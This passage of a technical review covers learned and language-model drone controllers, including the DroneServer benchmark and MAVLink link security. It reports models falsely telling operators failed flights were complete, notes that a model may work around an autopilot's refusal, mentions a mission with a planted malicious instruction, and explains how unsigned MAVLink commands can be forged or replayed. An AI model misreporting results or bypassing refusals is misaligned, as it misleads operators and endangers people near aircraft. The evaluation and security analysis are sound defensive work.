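The ground-based version has an advantage during early tests because a crash cannot destroy the expensive computer. It also lets a real quadcopter fly in an empty room while the policy receives simulated camera images of obstacles, so a mistake causes a virtual collision.

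### A vision-language model above a policy

None of the policies described so far can follow an instruction such as "go to the trash bin". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can find the bin in a camera image but is too slow to stabilise an aircraft. *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) therefore places one above a planner and RAPTOR, with all the computing done on the drone.

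The model is a version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a small Nvidia Jetson computer. It receives a camera image and an instruction about every two seconds. It outputs either one of nine regions in a three-by-three grid, with a confidence score, or a report that the object is not visible. It never outputs a speed, a height or a motor command.

Other software turns the answer into movement:

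1. A depth camera measures the distance to the chosen region. The software uses the median distance *d* and the region's centre (*u*, *v*) in the image to calculate a point in space, *d* × ((*u* − *c*<sub>x</sub>)/*f*<sub>x</sub>, (*v* − *c*<sub>y</sub>)/*f*<sub>y</sub>, 1), where *c* and *f* describe the camera's optical centre and focal length.
2. A safety supervisor rejects the point if it lies outside a box around the take-off position. It also waits until the model has chosen the same region three times in a row with enough confidence.
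3. A planner called EGO-Planner maps nearby obstacles with the depth camera and calculates a smooth path around them.
4. RAPTOR, running on the flight controller, follows the path and commands the motors.

In 15 flights towards a bin, a chair or a fire extinguisher, the drone reached the right object 13 times. In the other two, it approached the right object but stopped more than 20 centimetres away after losing sight of it. The team also flew six times with obstacles in the way. The drone reached the bin in three flights and stopped just short in one. In the other two, the supervisor never approved a target, so the drone did not set off. None of the six ended in a collision.

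The supervisor is less useful when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Tayar and colleagues replayed 1,865 recorded images and asked the model to find a fire extinguisher that was not there. The model correctly reported that it was not visible in 66 per cent of the images. In most of the rest, it chose the central region, where the bin was. Requiring three matching answers in a row can filter out random errors, but not a consistent one. The bin was also inside the permitted box, so the position check would not have caught the mistake either.

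RAPTOR bypasses PX4's speed and tilt limits, so this arrangement relies on the planner's own speed and acceleration limits, which someone has to configure for each aircraft. If the planner sends a bad path, no conventional control loop below the planner limits the aircraft's tilt.

### A language model on the ground

DroneServer, built by Ramos Silva and Burke, connects a language model on the ground to an unmodified autopilot. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing software functions, or "tools", to language models. Without a shared standard, connecting five models to four kinds of drone could take twenty separate pieces of software. DroneServer's tools work with either autopilot and any model that can call functions.

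A command passes through several programs on its way to the aircraft:

1. The operator types a request, such as "fly 60 metres north and land".
2. A host program sends the request to the model with descriptions of all 98 tools.
3. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to use, for example a destination.
4. The host passes this to DroneServer, which checks it against fixed rules and either refuses it or sends it to the autopilot over MAVLink.
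5. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step.

The loop repeats until the model signals that the mission is finished or the host reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps. A small companion computer on the aircraft only relays messages over Wi-Fi. This model has more software between it and the motors than any of the others.

DroneServer's checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command, so almost all of the delay comes from the model. For long flights, the model can send the server a complete plan at once. The server then checks on the aircraft about every two seconds and can continue without the model. In one simulated test, a script with no language model started a survey this way. The survey ran for 37.8 minutes and finished even though the script was disconnected for four of those minutes.

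Ramos Silva and Burke also flew small real quadcopters in netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors. The models passed 25 of 27 scored flights. Each flight was low and slow, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would fly in the open, but they show that the connection works on real autopilots.

For fixed tasks, a language model may not be worth its delay and errors. An ordinary script using the same tools passed all eight missions it ran on simulated ArduPilot aircraft, and flew them faster than the models. The model is more useful when the operator's request leaves details to work out. In one simulated mission, the models had to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

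### Onboard and remote models compared

| Controller | Model size | Where it runs | How often it gives an output | What stands between it and the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Hegre and colleagues | About 3,200 parameters | Flight controller | 650 times a second | Rescaling of the motor commands |
| RAPTOR | 2,084 parameters | Flight controller | 100 times a second in training | Conversion to the autopilot's motor layout |
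| E2E-Fly policy | Small network | Companion computer or ground | 30 times a second | Betaflight's rate loop and mixer |
| Vision-language model of Tayar and colleagues | 2 billion parameters | Companion computer | About every 2 seconds | Supervisor, planner and RAPTOR |
| Language model using DroneServer | Up to very large cloud models | Ground or cloud | Every 0.6 to 3.1 seconds (median, by model) | DroneServer's checks and the whole autopilot |

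E2E-Fly's measurements show that moving a policy onto the aircraft reduces delay. The benefit is less clear for language models. Tayar and colleagues' onboard model took a median of 0.79 seconds to answer, while the fastest model using DroneServer took about 0.6 seconds per turn, including the trip to a data centre. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

The onboard model was more predictable, however. The slowest of its 1,865 answers took 1.12 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second travels 5.6 metres, and a designer can leave that much space. No distance is sure to be enough for a remote model, because its response time also depends on the network and the provider and has no upper limit.

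Size is the main obstacle to putting a more capable model on the aircraft. RAPTOR's parameters fit in about 8 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. The vision-language model has about a million times as many parameters and needs around a gigabyte to store them, even at half a byte each. The largest models need far more memory than a small drone can carry, as well as heavier chips and more power.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this trade-off for military drones. It estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, assuming that models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate and hardware limits stay much the same. The estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model, not whether the model would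 be fast and reliable enough to fly real missions. GovAI considers today's general-purpose models too slow for many drone tasks.

Small language models can already be useful if the task is narrow. Ramos Silva and Burke tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on a laptop. Two of them passed only two of eight DroneServer missions each, and a third passed one. The tool descriptions filled 60 to 73 per cent of the text these models could handle at once, which may have contributed to the failures. When the researchers reduced the number of tools, only one of three models clearly improved, and most failures still came from the models' own mistakes. Tayar and colleagues' model is smaller than the largest of these, but it worked well in most flights because it only had to choose among nine regions.

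A remote model also needs a working link to the aircraft. GovAI points out that an enemy can jam or exploit this link, which makes remote models a weak point in war. The effect of losing the link depends on what the model was sending. A ground-based policy that sends rotation rates has to deliver a new command 30 times a second, so even a short interruption is dangerous. If a language model has already sent a destination, the autopilot can continue there or follow its failsafe.

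DroneServer has two links that can fail, one from the host to the model's provider and another from the server to the aircraft. Running the model on a laptop removes only the first. The four-minute disconnection in the survey test separated the script from the server, but the server stayed connected to the simulated aircraft, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone jammed the aircraft's radio.

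Onboard models have a different security problem, because anyone who captures the drone also captures the model. GovAI suggests that AI companies may therefore refuse to let militaries run their best models in combat zones. It expects militaries to combine the two approaches, running the most capable models remotely or on a few large, expensive aircraft, and simpler models on small, mass-produced drones.

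An aircraft that runs its model on board can still depend on outside signals. Hegre et al. and Tayar et al. both ran their networks on board, but their drones got their position from motion-capture cameras in the room. Outdoors, a drone would usually get its position from GPS, which an attacker can also jam.

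## How do learned controllers fail when nobody attacks them?

A learned controller can fail even when the link and autopilot work and no intruder is present. Language-model agents mostly fail by sending a wrong command, or a right one at the wrong time. Policies mostly fail when the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one they trained on.

### The DroneServer benchmark

Ramos Silva and Burke had language models fly aircraft through DroneServer and judged each flight by what the aircraft did. Most flights used software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real PX4 or ArduPilot software flies a simulated aircraft. Three earlier benchmarks involve no flights and score a language model's answers, conversations or plans about drones.

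The benchmark has ten missions, each a single paragraph of plain English with no worked example. Six are routine:

1. Take off to 20 metres, hover for about ten seconds and land.
2. Fly 60 metres north and land.
3. Fly a 60-metre square.
4. Upload a mission plan and fly it.
5. Fly out and return to the launch point.
6. Read and change an autopilot parameter.

Two more missions test safety. One includes an order to fly to a point outside the geofence, and the other includes a planted malicious instruction. The last two missions are to find and fly to the nearest hospital, and to supervise a long survey.

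In the main campaign, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew each routine and safety mission five times on both autopilots. The eleven include one model counted twice, with reasoning on and off. Smaller campaigns, including 27 flights of real aircraft, bring the total to 1,037 scored trials.

Once a trial began, the model issued every command to the aircraft. The trial was judged using a separate telemetry recorder, the server's log and a recording of the MAVLink traffic, none of which the model could alter. The researchers kept the model's closing report apart from this evidence so they could check the report against it.

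### How much the pass rates depend on the scoring

On the routine missions, the models passed 75.9 to 100 per cent of their trials on ArduPilot and 60 to 100 per cent on PX4. Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 per cent on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4.

Those figures leave out the ten-second hover in the first mission, because the original scoring checked only the height reached and the landing. If the hover counts, only one model reaches 90 per cent on ArduPilot and three do on PX4. The drop is steep because each mission makes up about a sixth of a model's routine trials, so a model that always gets the hover wrong cannot score above about 83 per cent.

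The models did not cause all of the failures. In 13 PX4 trials, DroneServer accepted a mission plan and reported that the mission had started, but never flew it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of these trials. Ramos Silva and Burke still count all 13 as failures because the aircraft did not fly the mission.

Other choices raised the pass rates. After trials had flown, the researchers made six changes that made passing easier, such as accepting an arrival within 20 metres of the target instead of 15. They also fixed faults in their server and repeated the affected trials, but replaced only those that had failed or been interrupted. Of 49 PX4 trials that had failed before one fix, 22 passed when repeated, 20 failed again and 7 had no valid repeat.

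A second attempt raises a model's expected score even if the fix does nothing. If a model passes a mission 70 per cent of the time and gets one more try after each failure, its expected score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91 per cent. Results vary enough between runs for this to matter. When the researchers repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, three failed. They describe the rates for repeated trials as upper estimates. Each model had at most five trials of each mission on each autopilot, so small differences between models mean little.

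### A language model has no clock

In the hover mission, the models were asked to hold position for ten seconds but held it for between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3. Only 26 of the 110 holds were within two seconds of the requested time, and 53 lasted less than eight seconds.

This happened because a language model can let time pass only by calling another function, so the models waited by repeatedly requesting the aircraft's status. The length of the hover was the number of requests multiplied by the time each turn took. The slowest model took a median of 3.1 seconds per turn, so it would need about three requests to fill ten seconds. The fastest took 0.6 seconds and would need about 17. The replies include no timestamp, so neither model can check how much time has passed.

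Real aircraft had the same problem. In nine hover flights, the hover time was never within two seconds of the time requested, although the aircraft always hovered long enough in the five flights where the prompt set a minimum. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a timestamp to every telemetry reply and a timed wait function to the server. A more capable model would still need at least one of these.

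A hover of the wrong length is usually harmless because the autopilot holds the position. The same error is more serious with velocity setpoints. A model might try to cover 50 metres by commanding 5 metres per second for ten seconds. If its timing were as inaccurate as in the benchmark, the aircraft would travel between 5.5 and 133.5 metres. With a position setpoint, the aircraft would still stop in the right place, though the timing error would change when it arrived.

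### "Accepted" is not "arrived"

In 20 trials, the largest group of failures, the models treated "success" from DroneServer's movement functions as confirmation that the aircraft had arrived, and sent the next command without checking. The functions returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted a command, before the aircraft had moved.

At PX4's default cruising speed of 5 metres per second, each side of the 60-metre square takes at least 12 seconds, but a model's next turn may come after one to three seconds. If the model sends the second corner then, the aircraft changes course after a few metres and never reaches the first corner. In the mission to fly north and land, the same mistake makes the aircraft land well short of the target.

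This mistake can occur in ordinary programs too, but a programmer can fix it once by adding a loop that waits until the aircraft reaches its target position. A language model may check the position on one flight and not on the next. The safer design is a function that returns "success" only when the aircraft has arrived.

Velocity setpoints make this worse, because the controller itself has to notice when the aircraft has gone far enough and send a stop.

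### Failed flights reported as successes

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission was complete. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts to find out why:

| Source of the false report | Trials |
|---|---|
| The server wrongly reported that the mission was complete | 5 |
| The server sent a true message that reads like completion, such as "success" for an accepted command | 23 |
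| Nothing from the server supported the claim | 34 |

In one trial, the model declared the mission complete in the same message that gave its position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

The benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how often a report of success is false. The models made 62 false reports of success. Even if they also reported success after all 913 flights that passed, at least 6 per cent of their success reports were false (62 of 975). That rate may be tolerable for a photograph that someone will look at anyway, but it makes a report of success a poor basis for walking up to an aircraft that has supposedly landed and disarmed.

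Models did much better when an error was explicit. DroneServer rejected at least one command in 27 routine-mission trials of the main campaign, and the models still passed 22 of those trials. They could correct a rejected command because the error message included the problem and how to fix it, but they had no reason to check again after a misleading "success" message. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore argue that a mission's status should come from the component that tracks it, such as the autopilot or the server.

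The harm from a false report depends on the last setpoint, as it does when a controller hangs. It is least after a position command and greatest after a velocity command, which can leave the aircraft moving while the operator believes the flight is over.

### When a script flies better

A fixed script made none of these mistakes. It passed all eight of its ArduPilot missions and, after the researchers repaired their server, all 40 of its PX4 runs with exact timing. Models supervised nine scored flights of the long survey and passed three. Those passes came only after the researchers raised the limits on turns and cost.

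Most of the benchmark consists of fixed tasks like these, which Ramos Silva and Burke chose to test the interface.

A model can handle unexpected events as well as open requests such as the search for a hospital. In one real flight, a model found that the aircraft was already armed and that the autopilot would not accept a take-off command. It read the flight mode and climbed with a relative movement command instead, a recovery nobody had scripted. This ability is useful, but it also means that a model may respond to a refusal from the autopilot by trying another way to get the same result.

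In another demonstration on real aircraft, models from five providers had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. All five succeeded on both aircraft, but the ten successes took 20 attempts. The researchers did not test ambiguous instructions or a change of plan in flight, where a model should have the greatest advantage over a script.

### From simulation to a real aircraft

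Developers usually train policies in simulation, where a crash damages no real aircraft. Training rewards whatever works on the simulated aircraft, so a policy can learn to depend on details that the simulator models inaccurately. Engineers call the resulting drop in performance on the real aircraft the simulation-to-reality gap.

Many small differences between simulation and real flight contribute to these failures. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) attributes most of the extra error in its real flights to changing battery voltage, inaccurate thrust measurements and uneven mass. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) adds wind and flight outside the conditions that the aerodynamic model covers. It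 also warns that reinforcement learning often produces policies that swing the controls from one extreme to the other. Such a policy can do well in simulation, but on a real aircraft it wears out the actuators and flies worse.

The gap between simulation and reality is sometimes small. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) describes the simulator in which PX4's experimental network learned to fly. In a test of a motor-level policy, the four motor commands settled at the same value in simulation but stayed different on the real aircraft, perhaps because its weight was uneven or its motors did not match. The aircraft still flew stably. *ASTER* (2026), which trained a policy to fly a quadcopter with a hanging load, reports that a single loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 seconds in reality, while a double loop took 2.87 seconds in simulation and 3.14 seconds in reality. The load stayed under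 control, but the real single loop took more than a third longer than a planner relying on the simulated time would have expected.

To narrow the gap, PX4 advises developers to make a measurement flight before training a network for a new airframe, recording the motor speeds needed to hover and estimating how the aircraft's mass is distributed. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) instead continues training the policy after take-off. It reports one real flight in which a policy followed a figure-eight poorly at first and much better after a few updates. This has a safety drawback, because the updated policy is no longer the one the developer tested.

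### Heavier aircraft and weak rotors

An aircraft can also change after its controller is trained, such as when a propeller chips or someone attaches a camera. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured in *MAVEN* how such changes affect policies that command thrust and rotation rates.

Researchers trained a policy for each of four simulated quadcopters, weighing 260, 330, 440 and 550 grams, and tested every policy on all four aircraft in a sharp turn. The 260-gram policy could fly the 330-gram aircraft but crashed the 440- and 550-gram ones. The 330- and 440-gram policies both crashed the 550-gram aircraft. The 550-gram policy flew all four aircraft through the turn, but took 3.16 seconds with the lightest, about twice as long as the policy trained for that weight.

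The heavier aircraft that crashed had enough motor power to fly. Even at 550 grams, the motors could lift 2.1 times the aircraft's weight. But the policy chooses the thrust, and the thrust that holds up 260 grams supports only 59 per cent of the weight of a 440-gram aircraft, which would accelerate downwards at about 4 metres per second squared until the policy reacted. The heavier aircraft also needs longer to brake. The rate loop beneath the policy corrects only rotation, so it fixes neither problem.

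Zhou and colleagues then weakened one rotor and flew 100 random simulated courses at each level of damage. A policy trained only on the intact aircraft completed 69 per cent of the courses when the rotor had lost 30 per cent of its maximum thrust, 11 per cent at a 45 per cent loss, and none at a 60 per cent loss.

Training on varied aircraft, known as domain randomisation, helped mainly with losses within the range used in training. A policy trained with losses of up to 50 per cent completed more than 96 per cent of courses with a 45 per cent loss, but only 31 per cent with a 60 per cent loss. MAVEN, which infers the aircraft's condition from its recent movements, completed more than 70 per cent of courses with a 60 per cent loss. According to Zhou and colleagues, it also flew a real quadcopter with a 70 per cent loss in one rotor.

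Here too, the damaged aircraft had enough thrust to hover. Each healthy rotor could lift 0.875 times the aircraft's weight, and hovering needs 0.25 times the weight from each rotor. After a 60 per cent loss, the weak rotor could still lift 0.35 times the weight. The policies failed because they kept flying aggressive manoeuvres that used up the reserve.

Marquis and colleagues trained a second network to find the aerodynamic variations that degraded the controller's performance most, and used those variations to train the controller. The resulting controller was more robust than one trained on random variations, but all the tests were in simulation, and the second network could search only within limits taken from flight data. Like domain randomisation, the method offers no assurance about an aircraft whose aerodynamics fall outside those limits.

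Changes in weight matter less when a learned controller sends position commands than when it sends rotation rates. Under PX4's position control, an aircraft with an added payload sinks a little, and the velocity loop increases thrust until the aircraft stops sinking. PX4 also flies automatic routes gently, which leaves thrust in reserve to compensate for a weak rotor. A policy that commands rotation rates has to correct for the added weight and keep thrust in reserve itself.

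### Delay and poor estimates

A delayed correction can make an aircraft oscillate. If the aircraft rocks from side to side and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the correction pushes in the direction the aircraft is already moving and makes the rocking worse. That delay is only 50 milliseconds when the aircraft rocks five times a second, compared with half a second for a slow drift with a two-second cycle.

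The same delay is therefore far more dangerous to a controller that balances the aircraft than to one that chooses where it goes. Like E2E-Fly, *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) simulates delay during training, with separate delays for the actuators, the sensors and the software that estimates velocity.

Eschmann and colleagues similarly found with RAPTOR that errors in the simulated mass or thrust mattered less than delays in the autopilot's firmware and state estimation. The small aircraft that bobbed up and down took their velocity directly from the motion-capture system, with no filter to combine it with other sensor readings. The researchers expect GPS drift to disturb the policy's velocity input in a similar way outdoors.

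PX4's rate loop uses gyroscope readings, so a late velocity estimate can push the aircraft off its path without directly destabilizing it. A motor-level policy feeds velocity, tilt and rotation into one network, so an error in any of them can change every motor command.

### The same task at three command levels

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the effect of the command level by training three kinds of policy with the same inputs and network design. One sent velocities, one sent total thrust and rotation rates, and one set the thrust of each rotor. The table gives the average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

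| Test | Velocity | Thrust and rotation rates | Individual rotors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, simulator matches training | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Hover, different simulator and 20 ms delay | 6.7 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Fastest race course, simulator matches training | 197.9 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| Fastest race course, different simulator and 20 ms delay | 176.7 | 14.9 | Crash |
| Hover, real aircraft | 6.2 | 4.4 | Not flown |
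| Race course, real aircraft | 200.8 | 53.0 | Not flown |

The rotor-level policies did best on the fastest course when the simulator matched their training, but at least one of ten crashed when it did not. The researchers judged these policies too sensitive to delay to fly on the real aircraft, which had a delay of 60 milliseconds.

A conventional controller that calculated rotor thrusts from a model of the aircraft also crashed on two of the race courses in the second simulator, so learning was not the only cause. A version that sent rotation rates instead finished every course. Both versions had flown all the courses accurately when the simulator matched their model.

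A rate loop helps because it corrects errors without having to know their cause. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, put an especially capable one beneath a policy that gets a fallen quadcopter off the ground and into a hover. It calculates the torque to command as

*M* = *M*<sub>est</sub> + *K*(α<sub>wanted</sub> − α<sub>measured</sub>),

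where *M*<sub>est</sub> is the torque the motors are producing now, estimated from their speeds, α is the rate at which the aircraft's rotation is changing, and *K* is a gain. If an off-centre payload twists the aircraft, the measured value departs from the wanted one and the next command makes up the difference. The real aircraft recovered with added payloads and in wind.

Rodriguez, Sayag and colleagues (2026), in *AcroRL*, had their policy give even higher-level commands. To flip a quadcopter upside down and back, the policy shifts the target position and chooses the direction of thrust, while a conventional controller stabilises the aircraft. They expected this to make the policy less sensitive to simulator errors. In real flights, the aircraft stayed within an average of 0.33 metres of its intended position.

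RAPTOR and PX4's network show that motor-level policies can fly real aircraft. Both can run on the flight controller, which avoids the delay of a radio link, and RAPTOR also adapts to the aircraft it is flying. Kaufmann and colleagues' motor-level policies had neither advantage, so their crashes don't prove that every such policy is fragile.

Policies that send velocities are safer but perform worse. On the real race course, they strayed about two metres from the path on average, while policies that sent rotation rates stayed within about half a metre and exceeded 45 kilometres an hour. Developers of fast drones therefore have a strong reason to use the lower control levels, where a mistake leaves the least time to recover.

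## Who else can send the aircraft commands?

Unless the operator has secured the link, an autopilot that uses MAVLink obeys anyone whose messages reach it.

Every MAVLink message carries a checksum and numbers that identify its sender. The sender fills in these numbers itself, so a stranger can copy the ground station's. The checksum reveals errors caused by radio noise, but anybody can calculate a correct one for a forged message, because nothing in an ordinary message depends on a secret that only the operator knows.

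An attacker can reach the command link by radio, over a network or through a cable. Many aircraft use telemetry radios at 433 or 915 megahertz. With version 1 of MAVLink, anyone able to transmit on the same frequency can inject commands, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). If a companion computer forwards MAVLink to a Wi-Fi or mobile network, other machines on that network may also be able to reach the autopilot.

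### A weakness known since 2014

J. A. Marty analysed MAVLink in a 2014 master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, using a real ArduPilot flight controller and a common ground station program. Marty showed that an attacker could inject messages, hijack an aircraft or block its communications in flight. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) credits the thesis as one of the first assessments of the protocol. In 2018, Kwon and colleagues confirmed that false packets and floods of traffic could disable a mission or leave an aircraft hovering partway through it.

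MAVLink 2 added optional message signing, but PX4 was slow to adopt it. In the forum thread *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked whether the project planned to support signing. Developers had not merged earlier proposals, including one open since 2021. One respondent suggested that there were probably better ways to secure the aircraft than adding more to MAVLink messages.

PX4 version 1.17 made MAVLink 2 the default. Operators can still use MAVLink 1, which does not support message signing, but they must select it. Version 1.18 reworked signing to follow the MAVLink standard, so it works with any ground station that supports standard signing.

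### CVE-2026-1579

In March 2026, the open default received an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-1579, after Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation reported it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The CVE Program's public record, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), attributes the vulnerability to MAVLink not requiring authentication by default and describes no programming error. Without message signing, anyone with access to the interface can send any message, including those that open a command shell on the autopilot.

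The record rates the severity as critical, at 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 9.3 under version 4.0. The scores are high because an attacker can read data, alter it and take the system out of service without needing an account, special conditions or a mistake by the operator.

The published score is also based on an attacker who can reach the aircraft from a distant network, so it fits a drone on a mobile network better than one with only a short-range telemetry radio. In CVSS version 3.1, the score is the sum of an impact term, here 5.87, and an exploitability term, here 3.89, rounded up to the next tenth, which gives 9.8 (critical). If the attacker has to be nearby, the exploitability term falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8 (high).

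The record's description applies to any PX4 aircraft that accepts unsigned messages. However, the record lists only one affected version, "v1.16.0 SITL", a software-in-the-loop simulation build, and marks others as unaffected by default. An operator who checks only the version number could wrongly conclude that a real aircraft is safe. Upgrading alone does not secure the link, because version 1.18 still accepts every message until someone installs a key.

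When published, CISA's advisory on the same vulnerability, *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), reported no known public exploitation. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a page on a commercial vulnerability tracker, still listed no evidence of any on 30 October. This is only mildly reassuring, because the vulnerability exposes functions that ground stations use every day. An attack might look like an ordinary command in the flight log, and an owner might blame a fault for the loss of an aircraft.

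### Is the open default reasonable?

PX4's developers leave the link open to make development and testing easier. They make securing the link before real use the responsibility of the system integrator, the company or team that builds a drone around the autopilot.

This division of work makes sense because the integrator chooses the radio and the network, which PX4 cannot control. A secret key built into public source code would protect nobody, so somebody has to install a different one for each operator. A key can also lock out its owner if every ground station loses it. The owner then has to delete the key file from the aircraft's memory card or reinstall the firmware through a debugging connector.

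The weakness of the argument is that the default stays in place when the aircraft leaves the workshop unless integrators change it, and they often seem not to. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes the uptake of signing as limited, and Konapalli and colleagues describe signing as often disabled. These sources don't count aircraft, so the share of drones flying with an open link is unknown.

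Research teams are especially likely to encounter the open default, because it was meant for the development work they do. But research aircraft can also fly outdoors, as RAPTOR did, and a stranger's command is as dangerous there as on a commercial drone. PX4's position is fair about who has to secure the aircraft, but it doesn't protect an operator who doesn't know that the aircraft needs securing.

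MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* recommends that the ground station generate the signing key and share it over a secure connection such as USB. Ground stations could offer to do this when they first connect, which would let developers decline and alert everyone else to the risk.

### How message signing works

Under the MAVLink standard, signing works as follows:

1. **Key.** One device, often the ground station, creates a secret key of 32 bytes. The operator installs it on the autopilot and on every device that the autopilot should trust.
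2. **Timestamp.** The sender adds the time to each message, in units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. Each timestamp must be larger than the last one from the same sender on the same link.
3. **Signature.** The sender joins the key, the message and the timestamp end to end and puts them through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a 256-bit number that looks random. The first 48 bits are the signature.
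4. **Rejection.** The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It discards the message if the signatures differ, if the timestamp is older than the previous one, or if it is more than a minute behind the receiver's own time.

Written out, with + meaning "followed by", the calculation is

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp).

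The sender never transmits the key with the message. If an attacker changes one digit of a destination, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker cannot calculate a new one without the key. A random signature has one chance in 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, of being right, so an attacker sending 1,000 forgeries a second over the radio would need about 8,900 years on average to guess correctly.

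The timestamp protects against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again. A recorded order to land has a valid signature, but once the autopilot has received later messages from the same sender, it rejects the order because the timestamp is too old.

This check can also block the rightful operator's commands. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, set a ground station's clock back to 1 January 2020, and the receiver rejected its signed commands. Under MAVLink's rules, each device should guard against this by saving its timestamp regularly, starting from the later of the saved time and the system clock, and correcting the timestamp from GPS or newer signed messages.

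MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves it only when it receives a key and when it shuts down cleanly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time may therefore be months old after a restart. Until the autopilot learns the correct time, it may be less protected against someone replaying a recording from an earlier flight.

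Signing adds 13 bytes to each message, or 5,200 bits a second at 50 messages a second. That would take up 27 per cent of the capacity of a slow telemetry radio (19,200 bits a second) but 2 per cent of a fast one (250,000 bits a second). The extra traffic may explain why some operators are reluctant to sign messages, but it doesn't explain reluctance on a modern network link.

### The limits of signing

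Signing does not hide anything. Anyone who can receive the signal can still read the aircraft's position, its route and the operator's commands.

A few messages also bypass the check, because some devices that send them cannot sign. PX4 always accepts unsigned radio status reports and unsigned heartbeats, the MAVLink messages that devices send to announce their presence. An attacker could forge a heartbeat and perhaps make a lost ground station seem connected. PX4 also accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft and possible collisions, but since version 1.18 it does so only on links that the operator has set aside for traffic receivers. PX4 now rejects forged warnings sent over the ordinary telemetry radio.

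An autopilot without a key cannot check signatures, so it must accept the first key it receives, whoever sends it. A stranger who sends a key before the owner does can lock out the owner, who then has to remove the key file by hand. An earlier version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes PX4 as accepting keys only over USB. In the current version, PX4 accepts them on any link, so the operator should install a key by cable before switching on a radio.

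Later changes are safer because they need a message signed with the current key, and PX4 refuses them while the aircraft is armed. An attacker who has stolen the key can send signed commands but cannot turn signing off in flight.

A key keeps working until somebody replaces it. PX4 stores the key in a readable file on the memory card, so anyone who finds the card from a missing aircraft can copy the key. If the operator used the same key for a whole fleet, every aircraft and ground station then needs a new one.

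MAVLink lets operators make the signing key from a typed password. An attacker who has recorded signed messages can test guessed passwords without contacting the aircraft, so a short password is much weaker than a key of 32 random bytes. MAVLink's developers advise removing signatures from telemetry logs, which makes it harder to collect data for this attack.

PX4's implementation of the signing protocol has also not had an independent audit. Reviewers examined the draft protocol, but code that implements a sound design can still contain errors.

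MAVLink signing protects only some connections. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, ArduPilot doesn't require signatures over USB, so that an owner who has lost the key can still connect, and it doesn't protect ports set to MAVLink 1. PX4 now requires signatures over USB as well. MAVLink signing doesn't cover ROS 2 messages on either autopilot. A PX4 operator could therefore sign everything on the telemetry radio while a policy on the companion computer flies the aircraft with unsigned ROS 2 setpoints.

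### Signing or an encrypted link?

An operator can instead secure the connection that carries MAVLink messages, using an encrypted radio or a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between devices. PX4's developers regard signing as optional on such a link. Good encryption uses standard methods that many experts have reviewed, and it keeps outsiders from reading or forging messages on the link.

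Common hobby telemetry radios can encrypt their traffic, but *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* notes that they use one fixed key for every radio in a network, so one captured radio could expose the rest. Some encryption methods also hide a message without protecting it from changes, so the encryption has to include a check that nobody has altered the data.

Where the encryption ends matters just as much. A 5G network encrypts the radio signal between an aircraft or ground station and the nearest base station, which then decrypts it and passes it on. In a simulated 5G network, Sonaglio and colleagues gave an attacker control of the ground station's base station. The attacker rewrote position commands after decryption, and the receiver followed the altered commands while the ground station's session looked normal.

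Adding encryption to the next part of the route, between the base station and the core of the network, did not stop the attack, because the attacker changed each command before that encryption began. Message signing blocked the altered commands. Commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, both in three five-minute runs with signing and in three without.

The test used scripts in place of an autopilot and simulated the radio signals, and it did not show how an attacker would take over a base station. It also did not show that VPNs fail, since a VPN running all the way from the ground station to the aircraft would have kept the base station from reading or changing the commands. But that VPN would usually end at the companion computer, while signing protects the message until it reaches the autopilot.

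| Threat | Encrypted radio | VPN from ground station to companion computer | Message signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads the telemetry | Prevents it on the radio link | Prevents it inside the tunnel | Does not prevent it |
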